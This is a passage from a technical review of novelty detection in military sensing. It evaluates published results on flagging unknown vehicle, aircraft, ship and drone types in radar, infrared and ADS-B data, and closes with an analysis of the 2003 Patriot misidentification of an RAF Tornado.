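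Lee and Kim set thresholds by the same rule before and after the swap. The Mahalanobis detector accepted 85.3% of known vehicles before and 85.9% after, but the share of unknown vehicles it flagged fell from 79.6% to 8.9%. Developers who could test only on known vehicles would have considered the two detectors equally good.

Three other splits used the same share of the training data. The table gives AUROC values for all five.

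| Known types | Unknown types | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2S1, BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60, BTR-70 | D7, T-62, T-72, ZIL-131, ZSU-23 | 0.910 | 0.878 |
| D7, T-62, T-72, ZIL-131, ZSU-23 | 2S1, BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60, BTR-70 | 0.449 | 0.631 |
| 2S1, BRDM-2, BTR-60, T-62, T-72 | BMP-2, BTR-70, D7, ZIL-131, ZSU-23 | 0.716 | 0.840 |
| BRDM-2, BTR-60, D7, T-62, T-72, ZIL-131, ZSU-23 | 2S1, BMP-2, BTR-70 | 0.463 | 0.911 |
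| 2S1, BMP-2, BRDM-2 | The other seven | 0.918 | 0.937 |

The Mahalanobis distance did worse than guessing in two splits. The 2S1 and the BMP-2 were unknown in both, and together they made up 64% of the unknown test images in one split and 86% in the other. Both vehicles were known in the two splits with the best results. The method may therefore have had particular trouble with these two vehicles, but Lee and Kim give no results by vehicle type that could confirm this.

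The swap probably changed the features the network learned. Similar appearance alone cannot explain the effect, because a tank and a BMP-2 look equally alike whichever one is the known type. Before the swap, the network had to distinguish a BTR-60 from a BTR-70, which requires fine detail. Afterwards, apart from the two tanks, the known types were as different as a bulldozer and a truck, so coarser features may have been enough. The network trained to separate airplanes, cats and trucks failed in a similar way when it gave dogs almost the same features as cats.

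The nearest-neighbour score was almost twice the Mahalanobis score in the fourth row but slightly lower in the first. A developer who chose between them using only the first split would therefore have picked the one that failed in the fourth.

An average over several unknown types can also be high when the detector fails completely on one of them. In the fourth row, the BTR-70 was unknown while the similar BTR-60 was known, yet the nearest-neighbour score reached an AUROC of 0.911 across the three unknown vehicles. Only 195 of the 1,355 unknown test images showed a BTR-70. If the score had done no better than guessing on the BTR-70 and reached an AUROC of 0.98 on the other two vehicles, the average would still have been 0.91.

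### Why a good AUROC came with few flags

With all the training data and the original groups, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.929 but flagged only 8.65% of unknown vehicles because of how Lee and Kim set the thresholds. They calculated a separate score for each known type and set each threshold at the highest score among that type's training images. The detector flagged an input only if its scores exceeded all five thresholds.

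The next table shows how the same detector behaved as they reduced the number of training images.

| Training images | AUROC | Known vehicles accepted | Unknown vehicles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,784 | 0.929 | 98.7% | 8.7% |
| 893 | 0.922 | 98.4% | 25.6% |
| 448 | 0.910 | 85.3% | 79.6% |
| 180 | 0.849 | 1.9% | 100% |
| 90 | 0.799 | 0.7% | 100% |

The AUROC barely changed in the first three rows, so the detector separated known from unknown vehicles almost equally well in each. But the threshold moved, because the most unusual training image of each type determined it. With all the data, that image had the highest of several hundred scores, which is usually extreme. With fewer images, the highest score tended to be lower, so the detector flagged more.

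With 180 or fewer training images, the detector flagged almost everything, including 98% or more of the known vehicles, so a 100% detection rate is worthless under these conditions. The covariance matrix was probably fitted too closely to so few images, which gives the training images small distances and any new image, whether of a known or unknown vehicle, a large one.

The balanced result with 448 images was therefore largely a coincidence. A separate calibration set would have given a more sensible threshold in every row. For the full data, Lee and Kim report an FPR95 of 34.4% but do not state which inputs they count as positives. If the known vehicles are the positives, a threshold that accepted 95% of them would have flagged about 66% of the unknowns instead of 8.65%.

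To calculate the AUROC values, Lee and Kim had to combine the separate scores for the known types into one number, using a formula with a constant that they set to 120. They note that they did not optimise this constant and that other values could change the AUROC considerably. Their tables give no range of results across repeated training runs, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

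### Subtracting the features of known vehicles

Lee and Kim's own method compares a new image directly with training images of each known type. It first rescales each image's list of features to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It then subtracts the list for a training image from the list for the new image, feature by feature. The differences are called residuals, and their variance is

variance of the residuals = 2(1 − ρ)

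where ρ is the correlation between the two lists. If the new image shows a known BMP-2 and its correlation with a training image of a BMP-2 is 0.9, the variance is 0.2. If a new launcher has a correlation of only 0.3 with the same image, the variance is 1.4. The method repeats this for a tenth of the training images of every known type, and a vehicle that matches none of the types should stand out.

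The subtraction is meant to cancel what the two images share apart from the vehicle, such as echoes from similar grass. It cannot cancel random noise, which differs between images. It also requires similar surroundings in both images, as in MSTAR, so the results may not carry over to a launcher parked in a wood or between buildings.

Lee and Kim then applied existing scores to the residuals instead of the original features. The table compares AUROC values before and after Lee and Kim swapped the two groups of five vehicles, again with a quarter of the training data.

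| Score | Features, original groups | Features, swapped | Residuals, original groups | Residuals, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.910 | 0.449 | 0.869 | 0.631 |
| OpenMax | 0.742 | 0.615 | 0.831 | 0.650 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.878 | 0.631 | 0.849 | 0.594 |
| ViM (one of two versions) | 0.749 | 0.506 | 0.771 | 0.308 |

OpenMax improved in both cases. On the swapped groups, the Mahalanobis distance was no longer worse than guessing, but its result of 0.631 was still poor. The nearest-neighbour score became slightly worse, and ViM ranked most pairs in the wrong order. Lee and Kim had expected ViM to be a bad match for the new step because it already calculates its own residual. No method reached 0.66 on the swapped groups, with or without the new step.

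With the preset thresholds and the original groups, residuals raised the overall accuracy of both OpenMax and the Mahalanobis distance for every amount of training data. With all the data, OpenMax accepted 89.4% of known vehicles, up from 62.3%, and flagged 85.3% of unknowns, down from 96.0%. The Mahalanobis detector did best with 448 images, where it accepted 87.8% of known vehicles, up from 85.3%, and flagged 88.9% of unknowns, up from 79.6%. Residuals did not solve the problem of where to put the threshold. With all the data, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose from 0.929 to 0.970, but it flagged only 17.23% of unknowns, up from 8.65%. With 90 images, residuals reduced the share of unknowns it flagged from 100% to 6.3%.

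One of Lee and Kim's comparisons suggests that the subtraction does not always add information. A score based on the correlation between feature lists had an AUROC of 0.921 with all the data, and the same score calculated from residuals also had 0.921. They expected this similarity because the variance of the residuals depends only on the correlation. The gains for OpenMax and the Mahalanobis distance probably come from putting the data in a form that suits those methods' assumptions.

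### Later tests on vehicles

Rainey and colleagues, from US Navy and Air Force laboratories and an industrial partner, trained networks on simulated radar images of ten MSTAR vehicles with heavy artificial noise. They tested the networks under new conditions and on very different images, but not on new vehicle types. With each of the four networks they examined closely, their nearest-neighbour detector flagged all 7,200 photographs of small objects and all 7,200 images of random noise. This is little evidence that it would flag a new tank, which would look far more like the training images.

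On real images from angles similar to those in training, the detector flagged between 16% and 32% of known vehicles, depending on the network. The most accurate of the four networks correctly labeled 91.7% of the accepted images and 77.8% of the flagged ones. But it also had the largest share of flagged images, as it did at steeper angles.

Rainey and colleagues also compared the share of images each network flagged with its accuracy, using 50 networks that differed only in their random starting values. For the real images at familiar angles, networks that accepted more images tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was only 0.30 to 0.36, which accounts for at most about 13% of the variation in accuracy. They found no significant correlation for the other sets of radar images.

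A single result can also depend heavily on chance. The 50 networks' accuracy ranged from 10.5% to 95.6% on real images of two known vehicles taken from about 30 degrees. That set had only 114 images, but sampling error cannot explain so wide a range. Lee and Kim's network was tested with a much smaller change of angle, so its results may be more stable, but a test of new vehicle types should still repeat the training several times.

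Liu and colleagues mention rejecting new classes as a possible use of the larger ATRNet-STAR collection, but none of their seven test settings holds out a type. Their results measure how well classifiers recognise known vehicles, and the best classifier under familiar conditions was not the best in new scenes:

| Classifier | Familiar conditions | New scenes | Woodland only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARATR-X, pretrained on radar images | 96.4% | 19.5% | 2.7% |
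| ConvNeXt | 96.0% | 16.5% | 4.2% |
| HDANet, also trained to outline the vehicle | 89.1% | 33.6% | 27.6% |
| LDSF, uses echo phase and a graph of bright reflectors | 88.2% | 29.7% | 26.3% |

HDANet and LDSF seem to separate the vehicle from its surroundings better. Features that depend less on the background should also produce more useful novelty scores, although Liu and colleagues did not test this. In woodland, even HDANet mislabelled nearly three quarters of the vehicles.

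The collection could support a more demanding test of unknown types. Its 40 types belong to 21 subclasses within four broad classes (cars, buses, trucks and special vehicles). Testers could hold out the QQ3, a mini car, and keep another mini car, the EV160B, among the known types. Holding out every bus should be an easier test. In both cases, the same radar would have recorded known and unknown vehicles in the same kinds of scene. But the vehicles are all civilian, so a good result would not show that a detector could distinguish one tank from another.

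Using MSTAR's military vehicles as unknowns for a classifier trained on ATRNet-STAR would be a poor test of detecting new vehicle types. A detector could achieve a high AUROC just by recognising MSTAR's coarser resolution, which is 0.3 metres compared with 0.12 to 0.15 metres for ATRNet-STAR.

### Aircraft in a jammed radar signal

A radar can also identify an aircraft without forming an image. A high-resolution range profile records the echo's strength at each distance along the radar's line of sight, so the nose, engines and tail may produce separate peaks. It is quicker to obtain than a SAR image, but it has only one dimension and changes with the aircraft's orientation. An opponent can add false peaks or hide the real ones with jamming.

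In *JointHRRP-Net*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network could recognise aircraft through jamming. They added noise and one to four kinds of jamming to simulated radar profiles of 12 aircraft types. The strongest jamming had ten times the energy of the echo. The network produces one set of features for the aircraft and another for the jamming, then classifies each separately. It identified 94.0% of the aircraft correctly when all 12 types were known, compared with 86.4% for the best competing network.

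To test detection of unknown types, Zhao and colleagues divided the aircraft into nine known and three unknown types and applied OpenMax to the aircraft features. The detector accepted 99.75% of known aircraft and had an AUROC of 0.905. Accuracy on known types was 96.29%. The same four kinds of jamming appeared in training and test, so only the aircraft types were new.

They do not report how many unknown aircraft the detector flagged. If the AUROC and the acceptance rate come from the same score, the share could be anywhere between zero and about 91%. It could be zero because every unknown could score just below the threshold and still above nearly all known aircraft. It could not exceed about 91% because flagging a share t of unknowns while accepting 99.75% of known aircraft implies an AUROC of at least 0.9975 × t. Lee and Kim's Mahalanobis detector missed more than 91% of unknown vehicles,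 despite having a higher AUROC and accepting slightly fewer known ones.

The test also used only one fixed set of unknown aircraft, and Lee and Kim's results show how much that choice can matter. Zhao and colleagues do not state whether they retrained the stage that separates aircraft from jamming without the three unknown types. If that stage had been trained on them, the test was easier than an encounter with a new aircraft would be. The network also identified three real aircraft from measured profiles with 96.3% accuracy, but Zhao and colleagues did not use these profiles to test unknown types.

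### Ships and satellite images

Ships should be easier to detect than vehicles because they are large and often surrounded by open water, but recognising a new type of ship is a different task. *GEPC* (2026) tests only detection, using a novelty score on two public collections of SAR ship images. It treats patches of empty sea as known and every patch that contains a ship as unknown, so a familiar cargo vessel and a new class of warship should both trigger a flag.

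The score relies on a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that learns to remove noise. *GEPC* takes a model trained on ordinary photographs and applies it to radar images without further training. The method checks whether transforming the model's input changes its output in the same way. This could be useful where radar data are scarce, since training the model requires no radar images of ships.

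One of its two tests uses images of empty sea and ships from the same collection. The other takes the ship images from a different collection, so a high score could partly reflect differences between the collections, such as the sensor or processing. The first test is therefore better evidence that the score responds to ships.

Collections with labelled ship types exist, but they are imperfect tests of whether a detector can recognise unknown types. Liu and colleagues explain that researchers can label ships using global tracking systems, which produce some wrong labels. If 5% of the ships labelled as unknown actually belonged to known types, a perfect detector would appear to miss 5% of unknowns, and a detector that flagged all of them would look better than it was. Some ship types also have far more images than others. FUSAR-Ship has 5,243 images across 98 subclasses, an average of about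 53 each, and its rarest types have far fewer.

Satellite radar limits vehicle recognition more severely than airborne radar does. The large satellite collections that Liu and colleagues describe mostly have resolutions coarser than one metre, so a seven-metre vehicle spans fewer than seven resolution cells, compared with 23 in MSTAR. Satellites also observe from a narrower range of angles than aircraft do, which reduces one cause of variation among known vehicles but gives the system fewer chances to see an unfamiliar feature.

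Results on vehicles may not transfer to ships. Liu and colleagues trained networks on *ATRNet-STAR* and then gave them five labelled images per class from other collections. The earlier training helped considerably with vehicles and aircraft but had no obvious benefit for ships at sea. This suggests that the useful features are different for ships, so a novelty score that works on tanks needs a separate test on ships.

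### Which results are comparable

Lee and Kim's fourth split and Inkawhich's study of outlier exposure are the most closely matched experiments. Both used seven MSTAR types as known and three as unknown. Inkawhich used 25 labelled images per type and obtained an average AUROC of 0.840 over many random choices of unknowns. Lee and Kim used an average of 87 images per type and one fixed choice of unknowns, and obtained AUROCs of 0.463 with the Mahalanobis distance and 0.911 with the nearest-neighbour score.

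These figures do not show which method is better, because the networks, the amounts of data and the unknown types all differ. Inkawhich's average is the better estimate of performance on a typical split, but an average of 0.840 could include some splits with values close to 0.5, so Lee and Kim's separate results are more useful for judging how badly a detector can fail.

The aircraft study also tests new types, but its simulated one-dimensional profiles are too different from vehicle images for a direct comparison, so the 0.905 it reports is not evidence that aircraft are easier to flag than the held-out vehicles in Inkawhich's study. *ATRNet-STAR* and the work by Rainey and colleagues measure the effect of new conditions, and *GEPC* measures whether a ship is present. None of these three estimates how often a detector would flag a new type of tank.

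### Infrared images

An infrared camera records the heat that objects give off, so its images have no radar speckle and show a vehicle's outline much as a photograph would. A vehicle's appearance in these images depends strongly on its recent use. A tank that has just been driven has a hot engine deck, exhaust and tracks. After a night with its engine off, the same tank may be as cold as the ground, and around dawn and dusk it can be almost invisible because its temperature is close to the background's.

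In infrared images, a detector can mistake a known vehicle with an unfamiliar heat pattern for a new type, just as it can in radar images when the viewing angle is unfamiliar. If the training images show only tanks with warm engines, a cold tank may get a higher novelty score than a new launcher whose engine is running. Sunlight, rain and camouflage nets also change the heat pattern. Developers can reduce this problem by recording each known vehicle hot and cold, and at different times of day.

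Testers should record known and unknown vehicles across the same range of terrain, weather and engine states. If all the known vehicles were running and all the held-out ones were switched off, a detector could separate them by engine temperature and get a high AUROC without recognising anything new about their shape. Testers should also report results separately for each held-out type and distance, because a missile tube that is obvious at 500 metres may cover less than one pixel at five kilometres.

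Radar and infrared often fail in different situations, so combining them can help detect new vehicle types. Trees near a vehicle may clutter the radar image, while its hot engine remains visible to an infrared camera from another direction. At dawn, a tank may be hard to tell from the ground in infrared but still return a strong radar echo. Combining the two helps less when a new vehicle uses an existing chassis, because a launcher built on a known truck keeps the truck's engine, wheels and cab in both kinds of image.

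## Unusual flight profiles

A flight profile is the path of an aircraft or missile over time, stored as a series of positions, heights, speeds and headings. A radar builds it by linking successive echoes into a track. Most airliners also broadcast their own position through ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast), which takes the position from satellite navigation and sends it unencrypted several times a second. Anyone can collect these messages, so researchers have far more of them than of military radar tracks, and most of the detectors described here were trained on them. A detector usually takes a window of messages, covering perhaps a minute, and gives it a single novelty score.

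A high score can have three quite different causes:

| What is unusual | Example | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The report | An aircraft broadcasts a position 100 km from where it is | A radar measurement |
| The flying | A known airliner turns back halfway along its route | A radio call to the crew |
| The aircraft | A new type of drone crosses a border | A camera, or a radar that can identify types |

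If an aircraft seems to lose height suddenly, its reports may be false, the crew may have an emergency, or the object may be a missile. The same track gets the same novelty score in all three cases, so operators need other evidence to tell them apart.

### Autoencoders for broadcast positions

In *Using LSTM Encoder-Decoder Algorithm for Detecting Anomalous ADS-B Messages*, Habler and Shabtai (2017) looked for false reports with an autoencoder, using reconstruction error as the novelty score. The autoencoder was an LSTM (long short-term memory) network, which reads a series one step at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier steps. Its encoder compresses a window of 15 messages, and its decoder rebuilds them. The detector scores each message as one minus the cosine similarity between the original and rebuilt values, then adds up the 15 scores. It flags a window if the total exceeds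 the 95th percentile for legitimate flights.

Habler and Shabtai trained a separate network for each of six routes, such as Tel Aviv to Luton, using 54 to 80 flights per route. Each network received the aircraft's speed, position, height and heading, as well as its distances to fixed points on the route's average path. They then altered 70 successive messages in each test flight. The ranges below cover the six routes.

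| Alteration | Altered windows flagged | Messages before the first flag |
|---|---|---|
| Values multiplied by random numbers between 0 and 2 | 98–99% | 1 |
| Messages from a flight between Thailand and Uzbekistan | 97–99% | 1 |
| Height raised by a further 400 feet with each message | 37–59% | 27–37 |
| Height lowered by a further 400 feet with each message | 45–65% | 26–35 |

The first two alterations are easy to detect because they can shift an aircraft's reported position by thousands of kilometres in an instant. Habler and Shabtai report that they detected every attack, but they counted an attack as detected if even one window was flagged. In the rising drift, the false height was off by 10,800 feet after 27 messages and 14,800 feet after 37. Air traffic controllers often keep aircraft only 1,000 feet apart vertically.

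The detector also flagged about 4% to 6% of normal windows, as expected from its threshold. When Habler and Shabtai required 15 flagged windows in a row before raising an alarm, the false-alarm rate fell to between 0.05% and 1.3%, depending on the route, and the detector still caught every attack. If a new window starts with each message, this rule delays the alarm by at least 14 more messages, during which the height drifts by another 5,600 feet.

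A single network may also miss a crash. It is trained to rebuild climbs, cruising and descents alike, and a crash resembles a descent, so the network may rebuild it well. *DAE* (Chevrot, Vernotte and Legeard, 2021) addresses this with a "discriminatory" autoencoder, in which one encoder compresses every window but each phase of flight has its own decoder. Software works out the phase from the data and treats any aircraft more than 300 km from both airports as cruising. A crash in mid-route therefore goes to the cruise decoder, which was not trained to rebuild descents.

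Each decoder has its own threshold, set three standard deviations above its mean score on the training data. Each window held 30 messages spaced two seconds apart, and the data came from about 1,000 flights within Europe. Chevrot and colleagues compared their method with Habler and Shabtai's and with an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and treats points that are separated from the rest after few splits as unusual.

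| Test | LSTM autoencoder | Discriminatory autoencoder | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual change in speed, flagged | 80.9% | 91.2% | 95.7% |
| Simulated crashes, flagged | 0.3% | 92.9% | 92.2% |
| Position shifted by about 132 km, flagged | 3.3% | 5.3% | 49.1% |
| Diverted Ryanair flight, flagged | 63.7% | 30.1% | 100% |
| Normal flights in Europe, America and Australia, wrongly flagged | 0.6% | 1.1% | 31.3% |

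Crash detection improved because of the separate decoders. The isolation forest detected anomalies well on routes in its training data, but it flagged nearly a third of normal windows as anomalous in the test that included other continents, so it would be of little use there.

Both autoencoders missed nearly all the shifted positions. The discriminatory version receives the distance between successive positions but not the latitude or longitude, and a constant shift changes that distance only when it begins or ends. Leaving out the coordinates helps the detector work far from Europe, but it also makes the detector miss an aircraft whose reported position is 132 km from its true one. The LSTM autoencoder did no better, although Habler and Shabtai included the coordinates in their original design. Chevrot and colleagues explain that the shift was too small to trigger alarms except when the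 values changed.

The Ryanair flight is the only real incident in the comparison. In May 2021, Belarus forced the aircraft to land in Minsk while it was flying from Athens to Vilnius. The position reports were true and the aircraft was an ordinary airliner, so only the flying was unusual. The crew sent an emergency signal about two minutes after changing course, and the discriminatory autoencoder flagged the turn before that signal. Chevrot and colleagues had labelled the flight as anomalous only from the signal onwards, so the earlier flags counted as false alarms. The score later returned to normal as the descent decoder took over, because the descent towards Minsk looked much like any other.

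If the scores followed a bell curve, only 0.13% of normal windows would exceed a three-sigma threshold. The discriminatory autoencoder flagged 0.4% to 1.7% of them, so high scores are more common than the curve predicts. With non-overlapping one-minute windows, a rate of 1.1% means about two false alarms in a three-hour flight. Chevrot and colleagues suggest adding higher thresholds to grade the alarms, since the false alarms they examined barely exceeded the threshold, while the Ryanair score reached almost five times the threshold.

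### Training on labelled attacks

In *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B* (2025), Ngamboé, Marrocco and colleagues focused on gradual changes, which earlier autoencoders had detected least well. They first trained networks to predict the next message in genuine flights, then trained the same networks on labelled examples of attacks in which the height rose by 82 feet per message, the speed by 1.9 knots or the heading by one degree. The final system combines four classifiers, one for each kind of attack and one for genuine flights, and picks the answer with the highest probability.

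The better of the two networks, an xLSTM, is a newer design with a larger memory. It scored an F1 of 0.989 on the kinds of attack it was trained on. F1 combines the share of attacks that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.910 on an attack absent from training, in which the aircraft seems to stop in mid-air. The other network, a transformer, fell from 0.943 to 0.832.

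Even the lower xLSTM score overstates how well the system detects unknown attacks. An airliner with a speed of zero is physically impossible, so a one-line rule would catch it. The system also has no "unknown" output, so it can only label the frozen aircraft genuine or assign it to one of the three attacks it has learned. As in outlier exposure, success depends on how closely new cases resemble the training examples.

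Ngamboé and colleagues compare their result for speed changes with the 0.939 that Chevrot and colleagues obtained. However, the two studies used different data and attacks, and the earlier autoencoder was trained without labelled attacks. The autoencoder that Ngamboé and colleagues used as a baseline had an F1 of 0.891. Its reported false-alarm rate of 1.2% cannot be right, because the accuracy and detection rate reported with it imply about 11.5%.

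The xLSTM system needed 7.26 seconds to classify a message, compared with 2.1 seconds for the transformer. Air traffic radars typically update every 5 to 12 seconds, so the delay may be acceptable for distant airliners. An aircraft flying at 300 metres per second would cover more than two kilometres before the xLSTM system classified the message.

### Adding up small deviations

A threshold applied to each window separately misses small deviations that last. Suppose an autoencoder's errors on normal windows have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, which puts the three-sigma limit at 0.8 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.4. The detector flags a sharp manoeuvre with an error of 2.1 but never flags a deviation that holds the error at 1.2, however long it lasts. Requiring several flagged windows in a row would not help, because no window exceeds the limit.

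A running sum solves this by adding up the amount by which each error exceeds a reference value, here 1.0:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + error − 1.0)

Normal windows subtract 0.2 on average, which keeps the sum near zero. The steady deviation adds 0.2 per window, so the sum reaches an alarm limit of 1.0 after five windows. The sharp manoeuvre adds 1.1 and triggers the alarm at once.

If normal errors follow a bell curve and are independent, the three-sigma limit causes a false alarm about once in 740 windows. The running sum causes one about once in 100,000 windows, according to a standard approximation. But errors in neighbouring windows are rarely independent. A strong headwind that raises the error to 1.1 for ten windows would set off the running-sum alarm, because ten excesses of 0.1 over the reference value add up to 1.0. Developers would need to choose the reference value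 and the limit using whole flights recorded in varied weather.

### Predicted positions and groups of tracks

Other methods predict an aircraft's position and use the distance between the predicted and reported positions as the score. In tests on ship tracks with only the positions altered, *Redefining Maritime Anomaly Detection via Equation-Grounded Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) found that forecasting errors revealed the changes better than dedicated anomaly detectors did. Several detectors, including some based on reconstruction, had AUROC values of about 0.44 to 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

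Prediction has its own weakness because normal flights can be unpredictable. *FlowATC* (2026) gives the example of an airliner approaching San Francisco, which may turn left or continue straight ahead depending on its runway and the other traffic, neither of which is visible in the position data. A model that predicts a single path will be wrong about some of these flights and give an ordinary turn a high novelty score. Developers could instead generate several plausible paths and measure the flight's distance from the nearest one, but a wide spread of paths would hide some real deviations.

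Park, Lee and Son (2026), in *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks*, combined prediction with clustering to find false positions caused by interference with satellite navigation. They analysed 607 million real messages from north-east Asia. They first used a Kalman filter, which repeatedly predicts an aircraft's motion and corrects the prediction with each new report, to pick out reports that implied a speed above 650 metres per second.

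Many of these jumps were only timing errors. Suppose an airliner flying at 250 metres per second sends two positions 500 metres apart, but the receivers' clocks put them half a second apart instead of two seconds. The apparent speed is 1,000 metres per second, although both positions are correct. Park and colleagues therefore fitted a smooth curve through the neighbouring reports from the same aircraft, leaving out the suspect one. They still treated a report as suspect only if it lay unusually far from both the curve and the preceding position. During one period of about five weeks, this reduced the number of suspect reports from 54,309 to 3,065.

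The last step grouped anomalies that were close in place and time and came from at least two aircraft. Jumps in the reported positions of several aircraft in the same area suggest a disturbed navigation signal, which could not be established by studying one aircraft at a time. On 5 January 2026, for example, six of the 14 aircraft crossing an area near Seoul showed false positions.

The method found 250 such groups while an official warning about unreliable GPS around Incheon was in force, and none in the four weeks before. An earlier method found 47 during the warning and 56 before it. The warning supports the new method's results but does not confirm individual events. Aircraft also broadcast indicators of how accurate their position is, and more than 99% of the anomalies during the warning had good values. A monitor that relied on these indicators would have missed nearly all of them.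 However, a false position that drifted away slowly would not reach the new method's later checks, because it would never imply a speed of 650 metres per second.

Developers can also detect unusual flights by clustering past flights into common routes and flagging any flight that fits none of them. Ngamboé and colleagues note that traditional clustering finds isolated outliers but has difficulty with context. For example, an altitude of 10,000 feet is normal on a domestic flight but strange in the middle of the Atlantic, where airliners cruise above 30,000 feet. Ngamboé and colleagues also describe work by Olive and colleagues that first clusters the trajectories, then scores them with autoencoders. Such methods need many earlier flights in the same area, which are often lacking even for business jets and training flights.

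### From airliners to military tracks

Military operators cannot count on the data that these detectors use. *Tracking before detection using partial orders and optimization* (2024) points out that ADS-B tracking depends on aircraft choosing to transmit. A military aircraft may switch its transmitter off, and a missile has no reason to carry one, which leaves the detector with no input from the objects that matter most.

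Radar can follow aircraft that do not broadcast, but its tracks contain fewer points. With an update every 5 to 12 seconds, a window of 30 positions takes 2.5 to 6 minutes, in which an aircraft flying at 300 metres per second covers 45 to 108 km. The speeds are also less certain. If each position has an error of 100 metres and the updates are five seconds apart, the speed calculated from two positions has an error of about 28 metres per second, enough to make a steady flight look erratic.

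Gaps and false echoes also make detection harder. Rouzoumka and colleagues note that clutter can change from place to place and from one radar scan to the next. The ADS-B studies avoided much of this problem by cleaning their data. The 2024 tracking study discarded very sparse tracks by hand and added points to some of the others, while Ngamboé and colleagues left out flights with missing data. A military system cannot discard a track because it has gaps, since an aircraft flying low behind hills produces that kind of track.

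A flight can be unusual without being hostile. Airliners divert around storms, helicopters circle over accidents and student pilots fly erratically. Conversely, an attacking aircraft can fly straight and level along a normal route.

### Tracks of drones, birds and missiles

Recent work on military and drone tracks deals mostly with known classes. In *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026) distinguished eight classes, including bombers, airliners, small drones and air-to-air missiles. They found no public data set, so they simulated 500 flights of 20 seconds per class. Their system examines one second at a time and combines the outputs of three classifiers over the flight. It was 88% accurate, compared with 81% for the best single classifier.

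Bombers and airliners were hard to separate because the simulation gave both types speeds of 75 to 105 metres per second and similar turning rates. When classifiers disagree about such a pair, the method can output "bomber or airliner". Suppose one classifier assigns 0.9 to "bomber" and another assigns 0.9 to "airliner", each leaving 0.1 for "any class". The conflict between them is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Dempster's rule, the standard way to combine such evidence, discards the conflict and gives each label 0.47. Bhutia and colleagues assign it to the pair instead, which better reflects the evidence when the aircraft is a known type. When they judged whole flights, they counted a pair as correct if it contained the right class, so part of the measured success may come from less specific answers.

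This kind of doubt is of limited use for detecting unknown aircraft. A new drone flying at 90 metres per second would match the speed of the simulated small civilian aircraft and might cause no disagreement. The simulated speeds are also questionable, since real airliners cruise at well over 200 metres per second. A detector that learned these ranges would treat a normal airliner as something new.

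Similar flight behaviour also limits the classification of drones. *Object Identification Under Known Dynamics* (2025) reports 96% accuracy in identifying drone types from their paths, with some confusion between quadcopters and helicopters. A new hovering drone would probably be at least as hard to distinguish from these two. Birds add to the confusion. *Deep Learning Based Multi-Level Classification for Aviation Safety* (2026) explains that bird radars record position, height and time but not species, so identification needs cameras or other sensors.

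A drone's flight path may reveal its purpose too late for anyone to respond. *DroneShield-AI* (2026), which lists typical flight behaviour by purpose, describes attacking drones as flying at 10 to 30 metres per second, losing height and keeping an almost straight course. The most informative period is the last five to eight seconds of the flight. At those speeds, the drone is only 50 to 240 metres from its target when that period begins.

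Some objects may never reach a novelty detector. *Cognitive Fusion of ZC Sequences and Time-Frequency Images for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that very small drones return weak radar echoes, which makes false alarms more likely, and identifies drones by their radio signals instead. *Needle in a Haystack* (2026) tracks drones with real data from 5G mobile base stations, where noise creates false tracks. After earlier filters, a network classifies each remaining track as a true target or a false alarm. This step is necessary, but it could discard a new kind of drone as noise if it moved differently from the targets in the training data. Testers should therefore count the unknown objects lost at this stage as well as those the detector misses.

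With missiles, an unfamiliar path does not always mean that a system will fail. *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets* (2026) tested a learned interceptor controller in simulation against two manoeuvres absent from its training, a vertical S and a weave whose frequency varied at random, and reported that it generalised well to both. A novelty detector might correctly flag these manoeuvres as new, but breaking off the interception would waste a good chance of success. Learned forecasts, such as those in *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures* (2025), could supply a novelty score for missile tracks, but an operator still could not tell from a large forecast error whether to trust the interceptor.

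### The Tornado shot down in 2003

In March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the official inquiry, reports that Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. People had written the classification criteria, so this was not a failure of machine learning, but it shows what can happen when a system assigns a flight profile to the wrong class.

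The Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered the flight profile, other characteristics and the lack of a reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. They were very broad because programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met them as it began its descent towards its base. The Patriot crew's display then showed a missile coming directly at them, and they had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

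The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. In open-set recognition terms, the missile class had a large open space risk because it included profiles far from those of any missile Iraq was likely to use. Tighter criteria would have reduced that risk, but they might also have excluded a missile that nobody expected Iraq to have.

A novelty detector trained on friendly traffic might have recognised the descent as ordinary, since the Tornado followed the published speed and height procedures. A detector trained on all traffic might not have helped, because a low novelty score would have meant only that the path was familiar, and the crew needed to know what kind of known object was flying it.

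Other safeguards also failed. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had limited information about surrounding air traffic. A missing IFF reply was therefore weak evidence of a hostile missile, but it was still one of the criteria for identifying one.

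The American and British accounts differ in emphasis. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the IFF failure and found that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence under existing rules. The British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame, and also named the wide classification criteria and the rules of engagement. However, the inquiry found that a reply to the encrypted IFF signal would have prevented the engagement.

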